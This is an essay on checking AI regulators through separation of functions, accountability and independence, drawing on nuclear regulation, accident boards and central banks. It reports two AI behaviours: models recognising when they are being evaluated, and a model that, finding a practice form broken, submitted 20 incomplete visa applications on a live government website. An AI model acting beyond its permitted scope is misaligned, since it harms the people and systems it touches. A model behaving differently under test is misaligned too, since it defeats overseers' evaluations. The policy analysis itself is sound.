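# Checks on the overseers: separation of powers and accountability in AI regulators and international AI bodies

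## What AI oversight bodies do and why they need checks

AI oversight bodies are institutions with a formal role in testing, restricting or sanctioning companies that develop AI. Most are government agencies, but private auditors and international organisations can also have this role. Debate about these bodies centres on their oversight of frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Laws identify these developers by thresholds of computing power, revenue or capability. A body strong enough to constrain such a company also has power that officials or the industry can use for their own ends. Constitutional writers have worked on this problem since the eighteenth century, mostly under the headings of separation of powers and accountability.

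### The powers and who holds them

An AI oversight body may demand access to a developer's models, including unreleased versions, and to its internal test records. It may also set standards that the developer has to meet, delay or block a release, or impose a fine. These powers are binding only where the law requires the developer to comply and the body can act if the developer refuses.

In December 2026 the European Commission's AI Office comes closest to holding all four powers. Under the EU AI Act the Commission can request documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, restrict or withdraw them from the EU market, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The British and American national bodies rely on voluntary cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute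 cannot compel disclosure, require changes to a model or stop a release, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, early 2026). The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit inside the Department of Commerce, which the Trump administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It sits below a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. Six companies have made safety pledges to the task force, but these remain voluntary, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). US states have gone further in their legislation. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report serious incidents but gives the state no power over deployment, and New York's new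 office in its Department of Financial Services gets its legal duties on 1 January 2027.

The federal arrangement rests on the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June. It directs agencies to design a framework through which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to qualify, using a classified benchmark of cyber skills. President Trump also specified that the relevant section does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The administration finished the framework in August but had still not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. The government usually relies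 on voluntary schemes, but it also has other powers over developers, as shown by its June 2026 order against two Anthropic models.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated, and almost no evaluation body has the power to act on its findings.

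### Why delegation is risky

Voters and most legislators cannot test a frontier model, so they delegate the job to specialists. This creates what economists and political scientists call a principal-agent problem. The principal is the public, acting through its elected representatives, and the agent is the oversight body that acts on the public's behalf. The agent knows more about the work than the principal does, and its staff may have different goals, such as a larger budget, less conflict, a minister's favour or a later job in the industry. The principal also cannot simply reward good results, because it often cannot tell what produced them. A year without incidents may mean that the regulator did careful work, that the companies behaved well anyway, or that the regulator missed what went wrong.

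Supervising an agent more closely helps, but it costs money. *Theory of the Firm* (1976), by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, divides the cost of any relationship between a principal and an agent into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on showing its good faith, and the loss that remains despite both. The paper is about company managers, but the same division applies to agencies. Past some point, adding another inspector to check the inspectors costs more than the misconduct it would prevent.

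AI oversight has a further information gap, between the overseer and the developer, because the body the public relies on must itself rely on the companies. Safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on outside assessors whom companies select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Full access would narrow the gap but not close it, because tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot prove that a model has none. Models can also recognise that they are being evaluated, with up to 80 per cent accuracy in research that Rost cites. Where the overseer's own criteria are secret, as with the NSA's benchmark, outsiders cannot check whether it applied them consistently.

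### Dividing power

One response is to divide power so that no single agent holds all of it. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), the French jurist Montesquieu distinguished the powers to make laws, to carry them out and to judge crimes and disputes, and argued that no two should be combined. He warned that a ruler or assembly that both makes and executes the laws can write oppressive ones to apply them oppressively. In his view, a judge who also makes laws has arbitrary power over citizens' lives and liberty, and one who also executes them has the force of an oppressor. The same reasoning applies to an AI regulator that writes a safety standard, tests a model against it and fines the developer based on the result. If it wanted a particular outcome, it could adjust the standard, the test or the fine to get it.

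Critics of the draft US Constitution quoted Montesquieu against it because it let the branches interfere in one another's work, for instance by allowing the president to veto bills. James Madison answered them in 1788. In *Federalist* 47 he agreed that gathering all powers in the same hands was "the very definition of tyranny". But he pointed out that Britain, Montesquieu's own model, had never fully separated the branches, since the king shared in legislation and appointed the judges. Madison read Montesquieu as condemning arrangements in which one department wielded the *whole* power of another. In *Federalist* 51 he wrote that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He argued that each department needs the legal means to resist the others, and that its members need a personal motive to use them.

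This dispute produced two designs. Strict division gives each function to one body and forbids the others to perform it. Mutual checks let functions overlap, so that one body cannot complete an important act without another. *Checks, Not Balances*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, traces both designs to the founding debate. The Constitution's opponents, the Anti-Federalists, wanted clear boundaries so that citizens could see whom to blame for a policy. The Constitution's supporters doubted that anyone could define "legislative" and "executive" precisely enough, or that boundaries alone would restrain an ambitious branch, so they relied on procedures that require several branches to take part. The article argues that the protection comes from each branch's capacity to check the others, whether or not it uses that capacity in a given case. It does not present this as the only plausible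 reading of the Constitution. Modern scholars often interpret Madison's line about ambition differently, as a prediction that the branches will be rivals.

An AI regulator could be built on strict division of powers or on mutual checks. Under strict division, a testing agency would never write the standards, but no other body would review its tests. Under mutual checks, the agency might propose to block a release and a separate panel would have to agree. This protects the developer from a rogue tester, but makes it harder to say who is at fault when a dangerous model gets through. Under the June White House order, the NSA director sets the threshold "in consultation with" the National Cyber Director and others. They can advise, but the text gives none of them a veto, so this consultation is not a mutual check. The order also creates no right that a developer or a member of the public could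 enforce in court.

### Holding a body to account

Dividing power limits what a body can do, while accountability concerns what happens after it acts. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must inform the forum about its conduct and answer its questions with reasons. The forum then passes judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Rost uses these three steps (information, debate and judgment) to grade existing arrangements. The US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices does well because manufacturers submit evidence, advisory committees discuss it in public, and the agency can recall a product. Frontier developers' voluntary commitments fail at every step. Rost says the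 grades are one analyst's judgments, but the difference between a power of recall and no power at all is clear without precise grades.

Transparency, control and responsibility are often mistaken for accountability. Transparency means that information is open to anyone who looks, but it does not require anyone to answer to a forum. Control means steering conduct before or while it happens. A minister who approves every test plan controls the testers, whereas a parliamentary committee that examines last year's tests and can cut the budget holds them to account without directing their work. Responsibility is a duty to do something, or the blame for failing to do it, and an engineer can bear it without ever being called to answer.

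In October 2026, Anthropic told the US government about incidents involving its AI models, some months after they happened, but the government's response set no clear penalty for companies that fail to report. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model went to the live State Department website, where it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. The task force replied that AI companies must disclose such incidents at once and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement and points out that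 it left unclear what enforcement or penalties a company would face for staying silent.

Overseers have to answer the same questions about themselves. CAISI used to publish reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, but stopped. Members of Congress began asking why in August 2026, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. They were ready to question the agency but no longer had new reports to draw on.

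### Misuse, capture and paralysis

Political misuse is the use of oversight powers to serve whoever holds office. A government might delay the model of a company that criticised it, go easy on an ally, or soften an embarrassing finding. CAISI shows how the opportunity for misuse can arise. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to two presidential aides. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings. Neither story documents a change to any finding, so this is evidence only of an opportunity for misuse.

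Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. This can happen without bribery. The UK institute sees unreleased models only as long as developers choose to show them, so it has a reason to avoid offending them, whether or not it ever acts on that. A small budget has a similar effect, because an agency with little money to build its own tests will lean on the companies' tests. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget according to ABC News. Capture is also hard to recognise from outside. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which could reflect a wish for a competent examiner or for a friendly one.

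An oversight body is paralyzed when it leaves its powers unused or never gets the staff and mandate to exercise them. CAISI had no permanent head as of November, after one director lost the job within days of being hired and the next resigned within months. In the EU, 14 of the 27 member states had not designated a national authority under the AI Act by the deadline that Rost cites, though those authorities mostly police uses of AI, while the AI Office handles general-purpose models.

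A remedy for one of these failures can worsen another. Job security for regulators makes it harder for a president to punish an honest finding, but also harder for voters to remove a regulator who has grown too close to the industry. *Trump v. Slaughter*, which arose from the dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member, concerned how far US law permits such security. A ban on hiring from AI companies removes one route to capture but excludes many of the people who understand how the companies train their models. The plan to bring CAISI's staff closer to the president alarms the critics, who think it invites misuse, but appeals to others as a remedy for paralysis because it might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

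Fast decisions can also leave less room for outside objection. The task force includes the director of national intelligence and senior officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. It responded to Anthropic's disclosure on the day it received it. Requiring several independent bodies to agree would have taken longer, but it would also have allowed someone outside the president's circle to object.

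The steps of accountability, such as reporting and punishment, can conflict. A candid incident report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer observes that safety researchers need exactly this information, and that a plaintiff or prosecutor could use it just as well. Heavier penalties give a company more reason to write a vague report, or to decide that a near miss was not worth reporting. Legal protection for candid reports would lead companies to submit more of them, but it would also spare some careless developers a penalty they deserved.

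## Separating rule-making, testing, enforcement and industry promotion

Separation of functions means giving rule-making, testing, enforcement, adjudication and industry promotion to different people or bodies. A legislature can require it inside one agency, for example by barring the staff who build a case against a company from advising the officials who decide it. It can also divide the functions among several agencies, each with its own head and budget. Dividing them within one agency costs less and keeps scarce experts together, but everyone still answers to the same leaders.

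A government overseeing AI can have eight functions. Before a model comes out, it may promote the industry, set the threshold at which a capability counts as dangerous, write the test standards, run the tests and decide whether the developer may release the model. Afterwards it may punish violations, hear appeals and investigate accidents. Governments have a long record of combining such functions in nuclear power and later splitting them.

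### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for licensing civilian nuclear power, an industry it was also supposed to develop. In 1961 the AEC separated its regulatory staff from the rest of the agency, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both. During the 1960s critics said the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. By 1974, according to a history by the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it.

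The Senate Committee on Government Operations' 1974 report on the bill that split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, called the agency's regulatory side "weak and undernourished". In 1969 regulation received $9 million of the AEC's $239 million budget for developing and regulating civilian reactors. By 1974 it received $54 million of $386 million, or 14 per cent, but the number of plants in operation, under construction or on order had risen from 104 to 247. The regulatory division had 1,400 of the agency's 7,439 staff. The commissioners left the division's daily work to a subordinate because their development work was many times larger.

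The original bill would have moved the regulators into a new commission but left the safety researchers in the development agency, so the commission would have had to borrow the agency's staff or hire contractors. The committee thought this would leave the separation incomplete, because the regulator would depend on the promoter to know what was safe. It gave the commission its own research office and guaranteed it access to the agency's laboratories. It expected the whole reorganisation to cost about $4 million a year more than the old arrangement, mostly for this research.

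President Ford signed the Act on 11 October 1974. The NRC and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which took over the AEC's development work, opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The promoter would still have far more money and staff than the regulator. *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), a White House file of advice to Ford on signing the bill, put the NRC's resources at about $140 million and 1,900 employees, compared with $4,193 million and 7,124 employees for the development agency.

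The split of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) gave the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) leaders who had no duty to promote nuclear power, but almost all of its staff came from the AEC. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's commission of inquiry, chaired by John Kemeny, found that some of the AEC's old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC's practices. The separation nevertheless survived attempts to dismantle both agencies in the early 1980s and remains in place, although the White House has taken closer control of the NRC since 2025.

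### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan partially separated nuclear regulation from promotion several times before its worst nuclear accident. Until 1978, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission directed the development of nuclear energy and had considerable influence over licensing. After a radiation incident aboard the nuclear-powered ship *Mutsu*, parliament created a separate Nuclear Safety Commission to advise ministers. But the same reform gave the licensing of commercial reactors to the trade ministry, which was responsible for developing nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety* describes these changes.

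An accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, killed two workers in 1999. The science agency that licensed the plant had not adequately assessed its hazards and later failed to detect violations. In 2001 the government gave much of that agency's safety work to a new regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which had about 260 staff. It placed NISA inside the energy agency of the trade ministry, METI. As a safeguard, the Nuclear Safety Commission grew from 20 staff to 92 and double-checked NISA's work. Critics still saw METI as both promoter and regulator of nuclear power, according to World Nuclear News' *New Japanese regulator takes over*.

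In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. In July 2012 a commission of inquiry appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company. The regulators and the company had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power, but the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) had not made the company fix the problem.

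The inquiry also criticised the Nuclear Safety Commission, which in 1993 had asked the power companies to write the justification for not planning for a long blackout. The commission was outside the trade ministry, METI, so METI's conflict of interest cannot explain this lapse. But its support staff came from the science agency, which developed nuclear technology itself. Moving a reviewer to another part of government achieves little if its staff and reasoning still come from those promoting the technology.

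Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission in September 2012. It belongs to the Environment Ministry, but the law that guarantees the independence of the country's competition authority also covers it. Its secretariat began with 460 people from the old bodies and similar organisations, according to *Japan gets a new nuclear safety body, now needs to write rules*. Yurman (2012), in *Japan launches nuclear safety agency*, reported that the authority started work before the Diet had approved its five members. Platte and Sklarew (2013), in *Post-Fukushima Nuclear Politics in Japan, Part 2*, warned that it would have to withstand pressure from the ruling party and the industry despite its limited resources. It has since ruled against an operator, rejecting the restart of a reactor at Tsuruga in November 2024 because an active fault might run beneath it.

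### The treaty rule and its limits

Japan already had a treaty obligation to separate nuclear regulation from promotion when it put the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, took effect in October 1996, according to the IAEA, and Japan was an early member. Article 8(2) requires each state to take "the appropriate steps to ensure an effective separation" between the functions of its regulator and those of any body "concerned with the promotion or utilization of nuclear energy".

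The article requires a separation of functions, so a government can argue that two offices in the same ministry comply. It does not define "effective", set a minimum budget for the regulator, or set rules for dismissing the regulator's head. The Convention also covers only land-based civil nuclear power plants, so it excludes fuel plants such as the one at Tokaimura.

Enforcement is light too. Under the Convention, governments report on their own compliance and answer other members' questions at periodic meetings (IAEA, 2024). No court or inspector can order a government to move its regulator. Outside review also has a mixed record. In 2007, four years before the accident, a separate IAEA mission commended Japan for updating its nuclear safety framework. A similar clause for AI would need to define separation, including who appoints the regulator, who funds it and who employs its researchers.

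### Accident investigators

A regulator that approved a product has a reason to blame an accident on something other than its own approval. US transport law deals with this by giving investigations to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board. The board began in 1967 with administrative ties to the new Department of Transportation. Congress cut those ties in the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, reasoning that the board would have to criticise other agencies and could not do so properly unless completely separate from them.

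The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot write safety rules or fine an airline. The Department of Transportation must respond to its recommendations but may reject them. In 1988, after a fire aboard an airliner, the board urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require smoke detection in a type of cargo hold. The FAA declined. In 1996 a fire in such a hold brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in Florida, killing all 110 people aboard, and the board later named the FAA's failure to act among the causes. Congress removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's statutory duties in 1996.

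The separation allowed the board to put the FAA's failure on the public record, but the board could not make the FAA act in 1988. The law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which eases the conflict between candour and punishment that Hoefer describes in AI incident reporting. Investigators still need help from manufacturers, whose engineers know the aircraft best. AI investigators would depend on developers in the same way.

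### The argument against combining functions

Lawyers worry most about agencies that investigate a company and then judge it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Officials who investigate a company for months may come to believe that it broke the rules.
2. People who have reached a belief in this way tend to give too little weight to evidence against it.
3. A company deserves a decision from someone whom the evidence could still persuade.
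4. So the people who investigated the company should not decide its case.

The second step is the most open to dispute, because the size of the effect varies from case to case. The conclusion concerns individuals, so it supports a barrier between staff more than a new agency. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main US statute on how agencies act, creates such a barrier in formal hearings by forbidding investigators and prosecutors to help decide the same case or a related one. But the rule does not apply to the agency's heads or to applications for initial licences. If Congress created a licensing system for AI models, a first decision on a new model could fall within the exemption for initial licences.

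An agency that promotes the industry it regulates may be too lenient with companies, rather than too harsh, as it may be when it both prosecutes and judges them. This leniency can come from the leaders' goals and budgets even if every inspector is honest, so separating the staff does not remove it. The AEC had separated its staff in this way from 1961, and Congress still found it necessary to abolish the agency.

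Some American judges and scholars make the broader claim that the constitutional separation of powers forbids any one agency to write rules, enforce them and judge violations. Herz and Stack (2022) reject this claim in *The False Allure of the Anti-Accumulation Principle*. They point out that Madison, whom its supporters quote, accepted a partial blending of powers, and they argue that agencies already work under checks from Congress, the president and the courts. In their view, the real concern is usually fairness to the accused party, which courts should examine as a question of due process, meaning the notice, evidence and hearing owed to that party.

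*Touby v. United States* (1991) concerned the attorney general's power to ban new drugs temporarily. The attorney general also headed the department that prosecuted people for breaking those bans. The defendants objected to this combination, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that the separation of powers does not govern how authority is divided within a single branch. An AI agency that declared a model dangerous and then took enforcement action against its developer could rely on the same reasoning.

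The leading due process case is *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). A Wisconsin medical board investigated Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions, and then planned a hearing at which its members would decide whether to suspend his licence. A lower court stopped the hearing, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that investigating and judging the same case does not violate due process on its own. The Court compared the board to a judge who issues an arrest warrant and later presides at the trial. Courts presume that officials are honest, so a challenger has to show that, given ordinary human psychology, the risk of actual bias is too great.

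Although the Constitution lets an agency combine functions, the agency cannot impose every kind of penalty by itself. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people facing fines for securities fraud have a right to a jury trial. Apart from such limits, Congress has wide freedom to combine or divide functions in an AI regulator. An arrangement that meets the constitutional minimum set in *Withrow* can still be badly designed.

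### CAISI and the three-function proposal

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, which has no regulatory powers. The department promotes American industry and runs a programme to export American AI. In June 2025 it asked CAISI to help guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. The department can also restrict developers. In 2026 it used export controls to force Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model, then lifted the restriction after informal negotiations.

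CAISI's position resembles the AEC's in one respect, since a single department is responsible for both the industry's growth and tests that might slow it. But CAISI cannot license or fine anyone, so its conflict of interest concerns what it tests and reports. The EU's AI Office has a related difficulty because it is part of the European Commission, which also funds European AI.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes splitting CAISI. Its testing of unreleased models and coordination among agencies would become the core of a new supervisor, separate from NIST. NIST would keep standards development, international coordination and the assessment of foreign adversaries' models. The supervisor would oversee a private industry body whose enforcement staff would be separate from the people who design its tests. A company could appeal to that body's board, then to the supervisor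 and then to a federal court.

Thomas would let the supervisor stay in the Commerce Department. The president can now dismiss the heads of formerly independent agencies at will, so in Thomas's view a supervisor will follow the party in power wherever it sits. That is a fair point about political control, but supervision would still conflict with industry promotion, because the commerce secretary would decide how to divide attention and money between testing and exports.

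In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose separating the funding as well, with three functions placed under separate institutions from the start. AI companies would not fund the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Industry would pay for shared testing infrastructure, perhaps through the engineering organisation MLCommons. Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. One possible pairing is RAND, which has experience with classified research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil rights.

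They base this on the record of credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They also want agreements to tie the companies' funding to access, including access to models used only internally, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw its funding or its access. A small group with security clearances would give the test designers intelligence about threats, but the government would not write the tests.

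The proposal is strongest on specifications, because a company that pays for the definition of safety can influence every later result. It is weaker on infrastructure. Software that tests a model with too few attempts or too little time can make it look less capable than it is, so companies that fund the software could affect the findings without changing the specifications. Nguyen and colleagues do not identify a neutral source of money, and a foundation whose wealth came from AI shares would hardly be neutral. They also do not say who would block a release, impose a fine or hear an appeal.

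### One model release

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that proposals for a private AI regulator often group rule-making, auditing, investigation, adjudication and enforcement under one label, although each raises different constitutional concerns. The practical concerns differ too. Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that completes at least 50 of 100 simulated cyberattacks, and a new model completes 52. The table shows one possible division of the work.

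| Function | Who performs it | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting the industry | Commerce Department | Deciding on release |
| Setting the threshold | Rule-making agency | Deciding on release |
| Writing test standards | Publicly funded standards body | Promoting the industry |
| Running the tests | Public-interest evaluators | Promoting the industry |
| Deciding on release | Licensing panel | Investigating accidents |
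| Punishing violations | Enforcement office | Hearing appeals |
| Hearing appeals | Tribunal, then a court | Punishing violations |
| Investigating accidents | Separate safety board | Deciding on release |

If the Commerce Department also decided whether the model could be released, it could dismiss three of the 52 completed tasks as measurement error to spare an exporter the delay. If the licensing panel also set the threshold, it could raise it to 55 after seeing the score, or lower it to catch a company it disliked. An enforcement office that heard appeals would be reviewing its own fines. If the panel cleared the model and an attack followed, the panel would be poorly placed to investigate its own decision.

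Writing the standards and running the tests are safer to combine. Testers are often the first to notice a faulty task, and they can fix it quickly if they wrote it. They may be slow to admit their own test is bad, but an outside group can repeat the test to check it. Expert testers are scarce, so this is probably the first separation to give up.

Dividing these functions among separate bodies lengthens reviews. With invented but plausible figures, an agency that both tests and decides might need 15 days for testing, 5 for the developer's reply and 3 for the decision, or 23 in all. A separate panel might need 8 days to decide, because it has to study a report it did not write, for a total of 28. If the testers then found a faulty task and waited a week for the standards body to correct it, the review would take 35 days. That exceeds the 30 days that Google's proposal, as Nguyen and colleagues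 describe it, allows for review before release. Each additional body with access to the unreleased model would also give spies another target.

Splitting these jobs also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a failure. Suppose instead that the model completed 49 tasks, went on sale without the safeguards and helped someone attack a hospital. The rule-making agency could say that 50 was a reasonable threshold, the standards body could say that its tasks matched the known threats, and the evaluators could say that they followed the standard. The panel could say it had no grounds to refuse. The safety board could work out which judgment was wrong, but only after the attack. A law could make the panel answer for the whole decision, including its reliance on the test and the threshold. The public would then know whom to blame, but the panel would have a strong reason to demand safeguards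 for any model near the threshold.

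## Independence and what central banks show about it

Splitting up an AI regulator's functions achieves little if one politician can give orders to every part. The usual remedy is independence, and central banks are its best-studied case. Economists have compared these banks' legal independence with the inflation that followed, in rich and poor countries over several decades.

### Kinds of independence

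A body has formal independence when the law protects it from outside direction, through rules on appointment, terms, removal, budget and mandate. Actual independence is how far the body makes its decisions without direction from politicians or industry in practice. In Argentina, the law gave the governor of the central bank a four-year term, but by custom the governor offered to resign whenever the government or the finance minister changed. Between 1950 and 1989, governors stayed in office for about a year on average (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992, *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*).

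A second distinction is between goal independence, which lets a body choose its own aim, and operational independence, which lets it choose how to reach an aim set by someone else. The British government sets an inflation target of 2 per cent, and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. The European Central Bank has more freedom. The EU treaties require it to keep prices stable but give no number, so it chose its 2 per cent target itself. An AI regulator with goal independence would decide how much risk the public should bear, while one with only operational independence would decide how to test a model and whether the model had passed.

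### The legal levers

The US Federal Reserve and the ECB use much the same levers, with different settings.

| Lever | Federal Reserve | European Central Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | President nominates governors, Senate confirms | National leaders jointly appoint the six-member executive board |
| Term | 14 years, staggered | 8 years, staggered |
| Renewal | None after a full term as governor; the chair's four-year term is renewable | None |
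| Removal | By the president, for cause | By the EU's Court of Justice, for incapacity or serious misconduct, at the bank's request |
| Budget | Own income, no annual vote in Congress | Own income and capital from national central banks |
| Mandate | Employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, unranked | Stable prices first, other EU economic aims second |

Shared appointment stops one leader from choosing only allies. Long terms carry officials past the next election, so they have less reason to time decisions around it. Staggered terms stop a new government from replacing the whole board at once. At the Fed, one of the seven governors' terms expires every two years, so a president should fill only two seats in a four-year term, but governors often leave early, which lets presidents fill more.

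Officials who cannot be reappointed don't have to earn another term, but they will all eventually need another job, perhaps in the industry. Protection from removal stops a government from dismissing an official over a policy disagreement. According to DLA Piper's account of *Trump v. Cook*, *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), a president must give a Fed governor notice and a chance to reply before removing them.

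An independent budget protects an agency from a less visible kind of pressure. Commissioners of the US Securities and Exchange Commission have fixed terms, but Congress votes on the agency's budget every year and can use the vote to influence its policy. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, therefore does not count the commission as fully independent in *Unelected Power* (2018). His definition requires control of the policy instruments, job security and freedom from annual budget votes.

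A narrow mandate gives officials grounds to refuse when a minister asks for something outside it, and it stops them from pursuing aims of their own. The Fed's mandate is looser than the ECB's because its aims can conflict and Congress has not ranked them.

### Why a government would tie its own hands

In 1977, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave an explanation for why elected politicians would produce too much inflation even though voters dislike it. In their explanation, monetary policy is time-inconsistent, which means that the best plan to announce today stops being the best plan once people have acted on the announcement. Robert Barro and David Gordon developed this idea into a simple model of monetary policy in 1983.

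Suppose a policymaker wants to minimise this loss:

π² + λ(y − y\* − k)²

Here π is inflation, y is output and y\* is the output that the economy can sustain. The policymaker would like output to be higher than that by k, because taxes and rigid labour markets hold y\* below the level that would be best for society. The weight λ is the importance of output relative to inflation. Output depends on surprise:

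y = y\* + b(π − πe)

Firms and workers agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect, πe. If inflation turns out higher, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms produce more. The size of this effect is b. The result follows in four steps:

1. Substituting the second equation into the first gives a loss of π² + λ(b(π − πe) − k)².
2. The wage agreements are already signed, so the policymaker treats πe as fixed. The loss is smallest where π + λb(b(π − πe) − k) = 0.
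3. The public understands this and expects the inflation that the policymaker will choose, so πe = π. The surprise disappears from the equation, which leaves π = λbk.
4. Without a surprise, y = y\*. The economy gets the inflation but no extra output.

With λ = 0.5, b = 1 and k = 4, inflation is 2 per cent and the loss is 2² + 0.5 × 4² = 12. A binding promise of zero inflation would give the same output and a loss of 8. If people believed a promise that was not binding, the policymaker could create inflation of 1.33 per cent, raise output by the same amount and cut the loss to about 5.3. People can work this out, so they do not believe the promise.

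In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a "conservative" central banker, someone who cares less about output, relative to inflation, than society does. If the banker's λ is 0.1, inflation falls to 0.4 per cent and society's loss, still measured with its own λ of 0.5, falls to 8.16. However, a conservative banker does less to protect output from shocks. If a shock cuts output by 3 points, a banker with society's preferences would let inflation rise by 1 point, which would limit the fall in output to 2 points. The conservative banker would let inflation rise by only 0.27 points, and output would fall by 2.73. Rogoff therefore wanted a banker who was stricter than the public on inflation but still cared about output. The banker also needs legal protection, because a government that can dismiss the banker can return to its old policy.

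### What the inflation record shows

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation. They found little sign that independence affected growth or unemployment. This fits the model, in which discretion does not raise output. But their method was simple. According to Parkin (2012), in *Central Bank Laws and Monetary Policy Outcomes*, they averaged two earlier indices and inspected scatter diagrams. Their data also began in 1955, and until the early 1970s most of these countries had fixed exchange rates, which largely determined their inflation regardless of their central bank laws.

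Cukierman and his co-authors studied 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. They scored each central bank's charter on 16 points, each from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent). A governor's term of more than eight years scored 1, and a four-year term 0.25. West Germany had the highest overall score in the 1980s, at 0.69, and Poland the lowest, at 0.10. Because practice can differ from the law, they also counted how often the governor changed. Iceland averaged 0.03 changes a year and Argentina 0.93. The legal length of the term explained very little of the difference in turnover.

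Among the 21 industrial countries, more legal independence went with lower inflation. The gap between Norway's score and West Germany's corresponded to money losing about 3 percentage points less of its value each year. Among the 51 developing countries, legal independence did not predict inflation, but the turnover of governors did. Where the governor changed every two years instead of every four, money lost about 7 percentage points more of its value each year. Part of this link arises because governors also lose their jobs when inflation is high. Cukierman and colleagues found that turnover and inflation each predicted the other a decade later. Low turnover does not always indicate independence, because an obedient governor may keep the job for years.

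Limits on the bank's lending to the government made up half of the legal score and accounted for the whole result for industrial countries. The rules on the governor's appointment, term and dismissal did not contribute significantly, and neither did the bank's stated objectives. An AI regulator could copy the rules on terms and dismissal, but it has no equivalent of the lending limits.

Later work has questioned whether independence causes low inflation. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that countries get low inflation when a powerful group wants it, usually the financial sector, and that the same group lobbies for an independent central bank. Once he controlled for the financial sector's opposition to inflation, independence no longer predicted inflation. Rogoff himself wrote in 2019 that the wording of the law means little without political support (quoted in The Unassuming Economist's *Central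 bank independence*).

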